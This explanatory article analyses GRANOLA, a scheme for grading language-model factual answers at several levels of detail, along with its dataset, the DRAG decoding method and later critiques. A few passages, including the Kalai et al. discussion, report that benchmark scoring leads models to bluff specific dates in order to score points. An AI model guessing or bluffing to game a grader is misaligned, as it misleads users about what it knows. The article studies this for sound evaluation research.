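# Gal Yona's GRANOLA: grading factual answers at several levels of detail

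## Why a correct but less detailed answer is marked wrong

To measure how many facts a language model has learned, researchers usually ask it short questions and compare each answer with a stored reference, called the gold answer. Many factual questions have several correct answers because people can state the same fact at different levels of detail. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. An answer's level of detail is called its granularity. A day is finer than a year, and a country is coarser than a city.

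In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva argued that standard grading ignores these levels and therefore underestimates what models know. They proposed GRANOLA (for "granularity of labels"), which grades answers at several levels of detail. Yona is a research scientist at Google Research in Tel Aviv who, according to Google Research's profile page *Gal Yona*, works on the factual accuracy of language models, especially robustness and uncertainty. Aharoni also works at Google Research, and Geva divides her time between there and Tel Aviv University.

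### How standard grading treats a coarse answer

The grading problem arises in open-domain question answering, where a model answers factual questions on any subject. Yona and her co-authors worked on the closed-book version, in which the model has no documents or search engine and must answer from what it learned during training.

Two measures have long dominated the grading of factual answers, and *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) defines both. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is identical to one of the gold answers, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer.

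The economist Mark Bils, the example that Yona and her co-authors use, was born on December 1, 1958. With that full date as the only gold answer, the two definitions give these scores:

| Answer | True? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 1958 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| December 1958 | yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1958 | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| December 2, 1958 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| March 22, 1958 | no | 0 | 0.33 |

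Exact match gives the correct year the same score as a false date. Token F1 can be worse, because it scores a date that is wrong by a day higher than the correct year. Less detailed place names usually don't get even partial credit. If the expected answer is "Barbican Centre", "London" scores zero under both measures because the two share no words.

### Three birthdays for Mark Bils

In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 "When was Mark Bils born?" more than once. They used temperature sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ between runs. The answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. All three dates are wrong, though the year is correct.

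A single answer would not have shown this pattern. Together, the samples suggest that the model had a stable belief about the year and none about the day, even though it gave a day each time. A grader that accepts only the full date would fairly mark all three answers wrong, but it would also mark "1958" wrong. Yona and her co-authors use the term "knowledge evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's knowledge and what such grading counts.

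Conflicting answers don't always agree at a less detailed level. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the true date is in autumn. The three answers share no month or season, so the honest response would have been "I don't know".

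Yona and colleagues conjectured that models add a day they have no basis for because they sometimes put other properties of a text, such as fluency or a format common in the training data, ahead of accuracy. Biographies tend to give birth dates in full, so on this account a model gives a full date whether or not it has the facts. Yona repeated the idea in a workshop talk on 9 November 2025, *Beyond Factuality*, describing it as a learned preference for a target output format. She linked it to questions about little-known people, for whom models tend to give a full date of birth despite great uncertainty about the day. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) starts from the same observation, that models may name a day or city when their predictions support only a year or country.

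Kalai and colleagues instead blame the tests themselves. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so developers who optimise models for benchmarks also train them to guess. They give the example of a date question, to which "September 30" is a bluff and "Sometime in autumn" is the candid answer. The Bils case fits this account well. Under exact match, "1958" is certain to score zero, while a blind guess at the day within that year has about one chance in 365 of scoring a point, so guessing has a slightly higher expected score.

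The two explanations are compatible, since a model could pick up the format in pretraining and have it reinforced later by graders that give credit only for full dates. The 2024 experiments cannot distinguish between them, because Yona and her co-authors tested only versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had already been trained further to follow instructions. In those models, a habit from the original text and a habit from later training would look the same. The format explanation therefore remains a conjecture, though there is better evidence for the behaviour it was meant to explain.

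### How often the level of detail is to blame

Yona and colleagues attribute roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between word matching and human graders to differences in granularity. They cite two 2023 studies for this figure, but only one of them measured it.

Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a widely used benchmark, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer, looking things up if they wished, and a third settled the 202 cases where they disagreed. They accepted 493 answers that had failed exact match. Of these, 15.0%, or about 74, differed from the gold answer in granularity. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both correct answers to when the fiftieth star was added to the American flag. The more common causes were different wordings of the same answer (50.3%) and questions with a list of possible answers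 (20.6%).

Even this 15.0% only approximates the share of correct answers marked wrong for being too coarse, because the category also includes answers that are finer than the gold answer. The team also filed the pair "1524" and "the 16th century" under numerical equivalence, although it looks like a plain difference of granularity.

The other study does not support the figure. In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) examined 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. They attributed 14 of GPT-3.5's 79 wrong answers (18%) and 9 of GPT-4's 59 (15%) to the wrong level of specificity. These are shares of what the researchers judged to be errors, not cases where a human overruled a word matcher. They count such answers as failures rather than as correct, because they require a truthful answer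 to be suitably specific. For example, when asked which profession Kōbō Abe and Agatha Christie had in common, GPT-3.5 failed by answering "author" where the gold answer was "playwright". The 10–15% claim is best read as one finding of 15.0%, from a small sample of one benchmark.

### Why a longer list of gold answers does not help

Benchmarks often have several gold answers per question, mostly to cover different names for the same thing. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, Yona and colleagues give the set "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican". A grader using this set rejects "London", which is also correct. Adding "London" to the set would make the grader accept it, but because the set isn't ranked, "London" would get the same credit as the name of the building.

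Adding less detailed answers to the accepted set replaces one distortion with another. If "UK" were also accepted, a model could score well on questions about places by always naming the country, and a model that could name the building would score no higher for doing so.

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues replaced exact match with language models as judges. Of the 493 answers that exact match had wrongly rejected, a judge built on InstructGPT still rejected 149 and one built on GPT-4 rejected 137. The judges accepted most of the answers that exact match had rejected because their level of detail differed from the gold answer's. A capable model judge is therefore much less likely than exact match to reject a correct but coarse answer. But a judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" still cannot record that one correct answer was more useful than another. GRANOLA records this difference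 by ordering the gold answers by level of detail and giving less credit to the coarser ones.

### Naming the level of detail in the question

Benchmark designers could instead leave the grading alone and remove the ambiguity from the question. In an appendix on future work, Yona and her co-authors give the example of changing "When was Mark Bils born?" to "In what year was Mark Bils born?". They add that changing a question may also change its answers and so complicate the grading.

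OpenAI built SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, on this principle. Its question writers had to make sure that each question had only one indisputable answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. Similarly, they had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". A Google team that included Yona later published a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of these questions (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleQA Verified*). A typical question is "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?", and the answer is June 24, 1896.

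Suppose a model answers "1896". The grader, a language model with written instructions, can mark an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. "1896" isn't correct, because it lacks part of what the question specified, but it is less clear which of the other two grades applies. Under Wei and colleagues' definitions, an answer that is incomplete but contradicts nothing counts as not attempted, and their instructions grade "more than 50k" that way when the gold answer is 120k. Yet the same instructions list "Malia." as an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Obama's children, while an answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. One could argue that "Malia." implies an only child, while "1896" implies nothing false about the day. The instructions do not settle this, and the version for SimpleQA Verified keeps both examples. When a third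 person answered 1,000 of the questions as a quality check, Wei and colleagues counted seven answers as wrong for being incomplete, such as a year where the question specified month and year.

The choice between the two grades affects the score. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, SimpleQA's main measure is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

so an incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted one. In neither case does the correct year earn anything. Wei and colleagues also point out that this measure always favours a guess that has a better than even chance of being right, which is a milder form of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

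Answer keys also need to be as precise as their questions, and SimpleQA's sometimes were not. Haas and colleagues found date questions whose gold answer was more or less specific than the wording called for, and corrected them against the sources. For numbers, they replaced a general rule about significant figures with an explicit range for each question. Small counts must still match exactly, quantities between about 50 and 10,000 get a margin of roughly 1%, and larger ones get roughly 5%. For example, the gold answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The key now accepts 8,199 to 8,365, so a reply of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. The margin applies even to a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, a sizeable shift given that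 the model had not changed. The ranges allow small errors but not deliberately vague answers, so "around 100k" still counts as not attempted.

Naming the required level of detail works well for measuring how much a model can recall. The model has a clear target, and the grader rarely has to decide whether an answer is specific enough. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand, they disagreed with the grader on two. The benchmark also shows progress between models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

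Such a test cannot measure whether a model picks a fitting level of detail by itself, because the question writer has already picked it. People asking a chatbot questions mostly write "when" and "where", which leaves the level open. Some evaluators now also discourage models from declining to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group has added an instruction to every question since 27 August 2026, telling the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%; across the models that Epoch AI tested again, the average fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction allows a fairer comparison of what the models have stored, but it also means that a model unsure of Mohammed Racim's birthday will now supply a day and a month, as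 ChatGPT did for Mark Bils.

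## How GRANOLA scores an answer

GRANOLA leaves the question as people would naturally ask it and changes what the grader compares the answer with. Each question has an ordered list of gold sets, A₁ to A_ℓ, instead of a single unordered set. A₁ holds the most detailed correct answers and A_ℓ the least detailed. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list could be:

- A₁ = {Barbican Centre, The Barbican}
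- A₂ = {London}
- A₃ = {UK}

Yona and colleagues define the scoring in two steps. First, the grader looks for the finest level that matches the model's answer. An answer matches a level if its token F1 with at least one member of that set exceeds a threshold, τ. The number of the finest matching level is called i*. Second, the grader computes two scores from i*:

- GRANOLA accuracy is 1 if any level matches and 0 otherwise.
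- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i* − 1)), or 0 if no level matches.

The parameter λ controls how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. With λ = 0.5, each step down the list multiplies the credit by about 0.61:

| Answer | i* | GRANOLA accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Barbican | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| London | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| UK | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Manchester | none | 0 | 0 |

If λ is close to 0, every correct answer gets nearly full credit, and informativeness is almost the same as GRANOLA accuracy. If λ is very large, only answers at the finest level get credit, as in standard grading.

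An answer of "I don't know" has an informativeness of 0 but is excluded from accuracy. Accuracy is therefore the share of correct answers among the questions the model tried to answer (selective accuracy). Yona used the same convention in her 2025 talk, where two correct answers, one wrong answer and one "I'm not sure" gave a score of 2/3.

The two scores need to be read together. Suppose one model names the right building for 60 questions out of 100 and answers "I don't know" to the rest, while another gets the same 60 right and gives false answers to the other 40. Both have an average informativeness of 0.60, but their selective accuracies are 100% and 60%.

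### The unstated threshold

Yona and colleagues plot how the weights change with λ, but they don't give the values of λ and τ that they used. The choice of λ doesn't affect accuracy, but it could affect which method has the higher informativeness, because a small λ favours methods that often give coarse answers and a large λ favours methods that give detailed ones.

The threshold τ affects both scores, and one example in the paper implies that it was below 0.40. Tilly Armstrong died in Carshalton, and the grader accepted "London" because it matched the coarser gold answer "London Borough of Sutton", with a token F1 of 0.40. The Guildhall School example above is simplified. In the dataset, its coarser gold answer is "City of London", which "London" matches with an F1 of 0.50.

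Such a low threshold causes trouble when answers at different levels share words. Dates show this most clearly. If the gold answers for Mark Bils's birthday had three levels, the token F1 scores would be:

| Answer | Against "December 1, 1958" | Against "December 1958" | Against "1958" |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1958 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| March 22, 1958 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

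With τ = 0.35, "1958" would match the full date and earn full credit despite giving only the year. The false date "March 22, 1958" would match "December 1958" and count as correct. Grading these dates as intended would require a τ of at least 0.80, but then "London" would no longer match "City of London", so no single threshold works for both questions.

The published results contain no date questions, so this version of the problem doesn't affect them, but milder versions may. Southern Utah University owns the Eccles Coliseum, and "a public university" has a token F1 of 0.40 with the university's name once the grader has removed the article. The accepted answer for Tilly Armstrong has the same score, so "a public university" would receive as much credit as the name itself. It is unclear how often this happened.

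A language model can replace the word matching while the rest of the scheme stays the same. Ellinger and Groh used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to judge correctness on questions from the same dataset, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 93% of 96 answers.

### Building GRANOLA-EQ

To test the scheme, Yona and colleagues added coarser answers to EntityQuestions, a dataset that Christopher Sciavolino and colleagues published in 2021. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Hand-written templates turn facts from 24 common relations into questions such as "Where was [X] born?" and "Who owns [X]?".

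Yona and her co-authors started from the test split and dropped eight relations, mostly because their answers were already coarse, such as the continent a place is in. From the other 16, they kept only the questions with a single gold answer. None of the 16 concerns a date, even though the paper uses birthdays to introduce the problem.

A coarser answer replaces an entity with something more general that is true of it. For example, if the question is who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English, the answer is Michael Madhusudan Dutta, and a coarser answer is "an Indian poet". Most of a person's properties would make poor answers (the paper's example is shoe size), so the team used the short description in each entity's Wikidata entry. Dutta's is "Bengali poet and dramatist".

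They then gave PaLM 2-L, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, the question, the original answer and the descriptions of both entities. Their prompt told the model to list answers from fine to coarse and to stop before reaching trivial ones, such as "a writer" for a question about who wrote a book. Some of the results were:

| Question | Gold answers, from fine to coarse |
|---|---|
| Where was Fiona Lewis born? | Westcliff-on-Sea; Essex; England |
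| Who wrote *The Adding Machine*? | Elmer Rice; an American playwright; a playwright |
| Who is August von Hayek's child? | Friedrich Hayek; an economist |

Ambiguous names were the main source of errors. In about 30% of cases, several Wikidata entries matched the same name. "Berlin" is the German capital, but also the name of places in Massachusetts, Maryland and Ohio. The team always chose the entry with the lowest identification number. This rule correctly selects the German capital for "Berlin", but for the question "Who is the author of Hollywood?", it wrongly selected the neighbourhood in Los Angeles.

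To find these mistakes, they repeatedly asked a language model whether the description fitted the question and removed the question if more than half of the replies were "No". This removed 1,409 questions (9.5%). They also removed questions with missing or duplicated answers, and deleted answers that were on a list of trivial ones, such as "person" and "university". In total, the cleaning affected 2,378 questions (16%). The final dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 gold answers each. About 60% of the questions have three levels and about 20% have two.

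### Errors in the data and later cleaning

Yona and colleagues checked a random 1% of the dataset by hand, which came to 124 questions with 358 answers. They looked for three kinds of error:

- **False answers:** they found none when they compared the answers with Wikidata.
- **Trivial answers:** 6% could be guessed from the question template alone, such as "a music label" in reply to which music label represents Sarah Buxton.
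- **Answers in the wrong order:** 9% were not coarser than the answers before them. For the Eccles Coliseum, "a public university" came before "a public university in Utah".

The absence of false answers is reassuring because PaLM 2-L sometimes added details that weren't in the descriptions. For example, it listed Paris, Île-de-France and France as Marcel Gaumont's place of death, although the description of Paris mentioned only France. But the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of up to about 1%.

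The errors in the order of answers affect informativeness more than accuracy. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a grader that matched answers perfectly, "a public university in Utah" would earn 0.37 for informativeness, while the vaguer "a public university" would earn 0.61. Trivial answers affect both scores, because a model can earn credit for them without knowing anything about the subject.

Later users have worked with a smaller version. Ellinger and Groh report 10,038 questions after applying the cleaning procedure of Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*. The only quality filter described there removes questions with more than four gold answers, on the grounds that such lists usually reflect inconsistencies in how PaLM 2-L generated them. This accounts for fewer than 150 questions (less than 1.2% of the data), but the total fell by 2,414. Most of the reduction therefore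 has no published explanation, and results on the two versions may not be directly comparable.

*Granuscore* uses GRANOLA-EQ to train a measure of how coarse a text is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure needs no gold answer. When Ellinger and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, it put 89% of the pairs in the right order.

### Whether a similarity score could replace the new labels

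Coarser gold answers would be unnecessary if an automatic measure of meaning could score "London" as a reasonable answer where the gold answer is "Barbican Centre". Yona and colleagues tested this with BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They generated answers from PaLM 2-L with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and used BLEURT to compare each one with the original, most detailed gold answer.

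| Standard grading | GRANOLA accuracy | Share of answers | Mean BLEURT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| wrong | correct | 5.6% | 0.28 |
| wrong | wrong | 44.9% | 0.26 |

BLEURT gave answers that were correct only at a coarser level almost the same average score as wrong answers. For example, "London" scored 0.06 against "Barbican Centre". This makes sense because the two phrases mean different things. "London" is correct because the Barbican Centre is in London, and a measure of similarity between two short phrases is unlikely to reflect that.

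The comparison is good evidence against using BLEURT for this purpose, but BLEURT dates from 2020 and was the only such measure in the table. Modern language models can correctly locate the Barbican Centre, and model judges did well in the tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, so such a judge could probably replace the coarser labels for measuring accuracy, though not informativeness.

### Comparing detail across different questions

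GRANOLA's informativeness score depends on an answer's position in the list for its question. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) object in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that such a measure is defined only for alternative versions of the same answer. It can rank "Essex" above "England" as Fiona Lewis's birthplace, but it has no basis for comparing "Essex" with an answer to a different question, such as "an economist" for August von Hayek's child. Both answers are second in their lists, so both earn 0.61 with λ = 0.5.

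An answer's position also depends on how many levels PaLM 2-L wrote. According to Ellinger and colleagues, "England" appears 487 times in their version of GRANOLA-EQ. It is the second of three answers in 114 cases and the third of four in 160. With λ = 0.5, it scores 0.61 in the first group and 0.37 in the second. Some of this variation is reasonable, since "England" loses more detail when the finest answer is a village than when it is a county. But if PaLM 2-L had left out "Essex" for Fiona Lewis, "England" would have scored 0.61 instead of 0.37, even though the answer would be no more useful.

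Goren and colleagues instead measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. For a claim about a person, they count all the people in Wikidata and then those for whom the claim is true. If the first number is N and the second is n, the information in the claim is

I = 1 − log(n) / log(N).

Wikidata had 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "is a person", scores 0. The calculation does not use a list of alternative answers, so it can also compare a birthplace with a profession.

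This measure relies on Wikidata, which covers only a small share of the people who have ever lived, so gaps in the database affect the counts. The formula also treats everyone in the database as equally likely to be the person in question, which Goren and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

Their objection is strongest when someone uses GRANOLA to compare results on different sets of questions. It matters less when several methods answer the same questions, as in the 2024 experiments, because every method is then graded against the same lists. Even then, a method that gives coarse answers mainly to questions with long lists would lose more credit than one that gives them mainly to questions with short lists.

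### Counting the cost of a wrong answer

Ellinger and Groh object that GRANOLA's informativeness measure gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of 0. They argue that a wrong answer is worse because it can mislead the user.

GRANOLA discourages some guessing. Suppose a model is certain of the country where someone was born but only partly sure of the town, and that the country is the second level in the list. With λ = 0.5, naming the country scores 0.61. Naming the town scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so guessing the town raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 61% chance of being right. Under exact match, any chance of being right would be enough. But a model that knows nothing can still raise its informativeness by guessing instead of abstaining, and can't lower it. Selective accuracy penalises wrong guesses, so the objection applies to informativeness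 alone, not to the two scores together.

An earlier training method had already included a penalty. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) gave a model 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A correct second-level answer earned 0.71 and a correct third-level answer 0.58. But they used GRANOLA's own scores when they evaluated the trained models on GRANOLA questions.

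Ellinger and Groh put the penalty into the evaluation and also replaced positions in a list with a measure of uncertainty. Let Ω_prior be the range of possibilities before the answer, Ω(ℓ) the range that remains after a correct answer at level ℓ, and Ω* the range that remains at the finest level. The value of a correct answer is

G(ℓ) = log(Ω_prior / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω_prior / Ω*).

A correct answer earns G(ℓ), no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. For dates, the prior range is 1,000 years and the finest level is one day, or 1/365 of a year, so the denominator of G(ℓ) is log(365,000). A correct year leaves a range of one year, so it earns log(1,000) / log(365,000), or about 0.54. A correct decade earns log(100) / log(365,000), or about 0.36, and a correct century earns about 0.18.

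The next table applies both measures to Mark Bils. The GRANOLA column assumes a gold list with five levels, λ = 0.5 and a grader that matches answers perfectly.

| Answer | GRANOLA informativeness | Ellinger and Groh's utility |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 1958 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| December 1958 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1958 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| the 1950s | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| the 20th century | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |
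| March 22, 1958 | 0 | −1 |

The uncertainty measure has the advantage of not changing when the gold list gains a level. Adding the season between the month and the year would lower GRANOLA's credit for "1958" from 0.37 to 0.22, but the credit under the uncertainty measure would stay at 0.54.

The penalty also changes when a model should abstain. An answer worth G is better than "I don't know" only if its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + G). This threshold is 50% for a full date, 65% for a year and 85% for a century. A model needs more confidence to justify a coarse answer than a detailed one, because a correct coarse answer earns less and a wrong one loses just as much.

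These numbers depend on debatable choices. If the question is about someone known to have been born in the last hundred years, a prior range of 100 years seems more natural, and a correct year would then earn 0.44 instead of 0.54. The penalty is also the same whether a date is wrong by a day or a century. Its size can change which model scores higher. On date questions, with a perfect score set at 100, Ellinger and Groh's fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B scores 37.5 against the original model's 20.0 when the penalty for an error is 1 point, but 57.0 against 59.0 when there is no penalty.

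The formula also needs a measure of the remaining range, which is obvious for dates. For places, Ellinger and Groh counted the 1,092 cities in their own dataset of well-known people. A correct country leaves 32 of these cities on average and earns 0.51, while a correct continent earns 0.18. Ten of GRANOLA-EQ's 16 relations, including authors, spouses and owners, concern neither dates nor places. Ellinger and Groh used four of these as a test, and for those they only ranked pairs of answers: a correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats an error, and the finer of two correct answers wins. This ranking doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another, so it treats "an author" and the author's full name as equally clear improvements on "I don't know".

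## How DRAG merges several answers into one, and what the experiment found

GRANOLA gives credit for coarse answers, but a model that always names a full date or a particular town rarely benefits. Yona and colleagues therefore designed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which gets coarse answers from a model without retraining it. They based it on how people answer questions. When asked for a date of birth, a parent will give the day for their son, may give only the year or decade for a celebrity, and will admit to not knowing a stranger's.

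DRAG has two steps:

1. The model answers the same question N times by temperature sampling, at a temperature T above zero.
2. A language model, the aggregator, reads the N answers and returns the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them. If they have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "I don't know" (IDK).

For Mark Bils, whose three sampled birthdays all fell in 1958, the result should be "1958".

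### The Leslie Ash example

The paper's main example asks where the actress Leslie Ash was born. The gold answers, from fine to coarse, are Clapham, London and England. Greedy decoding gives "Edmonton", which is wrong. Three samples give "Manchester", "Edmonton" and "London", and DRAG merges them into "England".

Standard grading marks both "Edmonton" and "England" wrong. GRANOLA accuracy counts "England" as correct, and it scores 0.37 for informativeness with λ = 0.5. The sample "London" would have scored 0.61, but the three samples don't show which of them is correct. Picking one at random would score only 0.20 on average.

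The merged answer in this example also depends on how the aggregator interprets "Edmonton", which is both a district of north London and a large city in Canada. If it chose the Canadian city, the answers would have no country in common, and it would probably return IDK. With the London district, it would still have to return "England", even though two of the three answers would be in London, because "London" is not consistent with "Manchester".

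### How DRAG differs from a majority vote

A common way to combine samples, called self-consistency, is to output the most frequent answer. In one example from the DRAG aggregator's prompt, the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. A majority vote would return "Hamburg", but the prompt labels this incorrect because it conflicts with Bonn and Berlin, and gives "Germany" as the correct result. A second example merges two full dates and a month, all in 1937, into "1937".

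Merging does not always do better than a majority vote. Suppose that each city's share of the samples equals its chance of being right, that "Germany" is the second level in the gold list, and that λ = 0.5. "Germany" then scores 0.61, which beats the expected score of 0.50 for "Hamburg", the answer in half of the samples. If three of the four samples had been "Hamburg", its expected score would have been 0.75, and the majority vote would have done better. DRAG returns "Germany" in both cases, because a single conflicting sample rules out the city.

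Taking more samples or raising the temperature makes the samples more varied and the merged answers coarser, which reduces errors but loses detail. With only one sample there is nothing to merge, so DRAG is the same as ordinary sampling. If a model names the right city in 95% of its samples, the chance that every sample names it is 77% with 5 samples but only 36% with 20, though in practice an aggregator that follows a prompt may overlook a single odd answer.

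Yona and colleagues don't report the number of samples (N), the temperature (T) or which model they used as the aggregator, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. When Ellinger and Groh retested DRAG in 2026, they used 20 samples at a temperature of 1.

### What the experiment compared

Yona and colleagues tested the medium and large versions of PaLM 2 (PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L) on GRANOLA-EQ. They compared six ways of getting an answer:

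- **Greedy decoding:** the model answers the plain question.
- **IDK prompt:** the prompt tells the model to answer or output IDK.
- **Uncertainty prompt:** the prompt tells the model to output IDK if it is not certain.
- **Level-of-detail prompt:** the prompt asks for an answer "at a level of granularity that fits your uncertainty", or IDK.
- **Majority vote:** the model answers N times, and the most frequent answer wins.
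- **DRAG:** the model answers N times, and the aggregator merges the answers.

They also tried taking a single sample, but left it out of the results because it was consistently worse than greedy decoding. Accuracy is calculated only on the questions a method answered.

Yona and colleagues graded every method twice, first against the finest gold answer alone and then against all levels. The coarser gold answers added only about 5 points of accuracy for the methods that neither merge answers nor ask for a suitable level of detail. This supports their view that models give detailed answers even when the details are wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points for the methods that aim at coarser answers. The knowledge evaluation gap therefore depends on how a model produces its answers as well as on how graders mark them, because accepting "England" makes little difference if the model always names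 a town.

For PaLM 2-M, the paper also breaks the answers down by the level of detail they matched. In the table below, the shares of coarser answers for the first three methods are 100% minus the published shares. The two accuracy columns are also calculated from the shares.

| Method | IDK | Wrong | Correct, finest level | Correct, coarser | Accuracy, finest level only | Accuracy, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
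| Greedy decoding | 0% | 50% | 43% | 7% | 43% | 50% |
| IDK prompt | 20% | 37% | 37% | 6% | 46% | 54% |
| Level-of-detail prompt | 21% | 36% | 36% | 7% | 46% | 54% |
| DRAG | 7% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 41% | 62% |

The paper itself puts the share of coarse correct answers under greedy decoding at about 5% rather than 7%.

### What the 20 points measure

The nearly 20-point increase in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between two gradings of the same DRAG answers, not between DRAG and greedy decoding. In the table, DRAG's accuracy is 41% when only the finest gold answer counts and 62% when all levels count.

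The improvement over greedy decoding is smaller. Accuracy at all levels rises from 50% to 62%, partly because the calculation leaves out questions DRAG did not answer. As a share of all questions, correct answers rise from 50% to 58%. DRAG would score slightly below greedy decoding on a benchmark that accepted only the most specific answer.

DRAG's advantage over the IDK prompt is clearer. Both methods reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to the mid-thirties, but the IDK prompt does so mainly by declining to answer a fifth of the questions. DRAG declines 7% and gives a coarse correct answer to 20%. It also gives slightly more correct answers at the finest level and slightly fewer wrong answers, so it scores higher even if coarse answers get no credit.

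The level-of-detail prompt is harder to assess. Yona and colleagues group it with DRAG as a method that gains nearly 20 points from the coarser gold answers, but the shares for PaLM 2-M imply a gain of only about 9 points. That model mostly abstained when given the prompt. PaLM 2-L may have followed it better, but the paper has no matching breakdown for it.

The paper's text gives another set of figures without naming the model. In these, the IDK prompt cuts errors from 42% to 31% with 17% abstentions, while DRAG has 6% abstentions and 16% coarse correct answers. They could be results for PaLM 2-L, although that model's error rate under greedy decoding is 44.9% in the BLEURT comparison. The effects go in the same direction in both sets, but differences of two or three points between methods mean little.

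About a third of DRAG's answers were still wrong. Merging helps only when the samples differ on the incorrect detail but agree on something true. If every sample is "Hamburg" and the person was born in Vienna, DRAG returns "Hamburg". If the samples are three English towns and the person was born in Wales, it returns "England", which is also wrong.

### Whether DRAG's answers are more informative

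Yona and colleagues also conclude that DRAG is more informative than greedy decoding. This is less obvious than the gain in accuracy, because DRAG gives fewer answers at the finest level (38% against 43%) and has to make up for them with coarse ones. Whether it does depends on how much credit a coarse answer gets, which is determined by λ, whose value is unstated.

The shares for PaLM 2-M make it possible to estimate the break-even point. The following is arithmetic on the paper's rounded figures, not a result that the paper reports. If every coarse answer were worth the same fraction w of a fine one, DRAG would score higher when

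38 + 20w > 43 + 7w,

which means w must be above 0.38. Under GRANOLA's weights, though, a second-level answer is worth some fraction x and a third-level answer x². Of DRAG's 20%, 12% matched the second level and 8% a coarser one, which can be treated as the third. The split for greedy decoding isn't given, so assume 5% and 2%. DRAG then scores higher when

38 + 12x + 8x² > 43 + 5x + 2x²,

which means x must be above 0.50. If all of greedy decoding's coarse answers were at the second level, the break-even point would be 0.54. A second-level answer therefore has to be worth roughly half as much as a fine one.

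With the 5% and 2% split, the average informativeness would be:

| λ | Value of a second-level answer | Greedy decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The paper illustrates how the weights behave with λ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and the ranking of the two methods changes within that range. DRAG is ahead on informativeness for both models in the paper's plot, so the λ used there was presumably below about 0.7.

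The values that Ellinger and Groh derived for places offer an outside check. In their scheme, a correct region is worth 0.80 as much as a correct city, and a correct country is worth 0.51 as much. With these values, DRAG would be ahead of greedy decoding if its second-level answers were mostly regions, and about equal to it if they were mostly countries.

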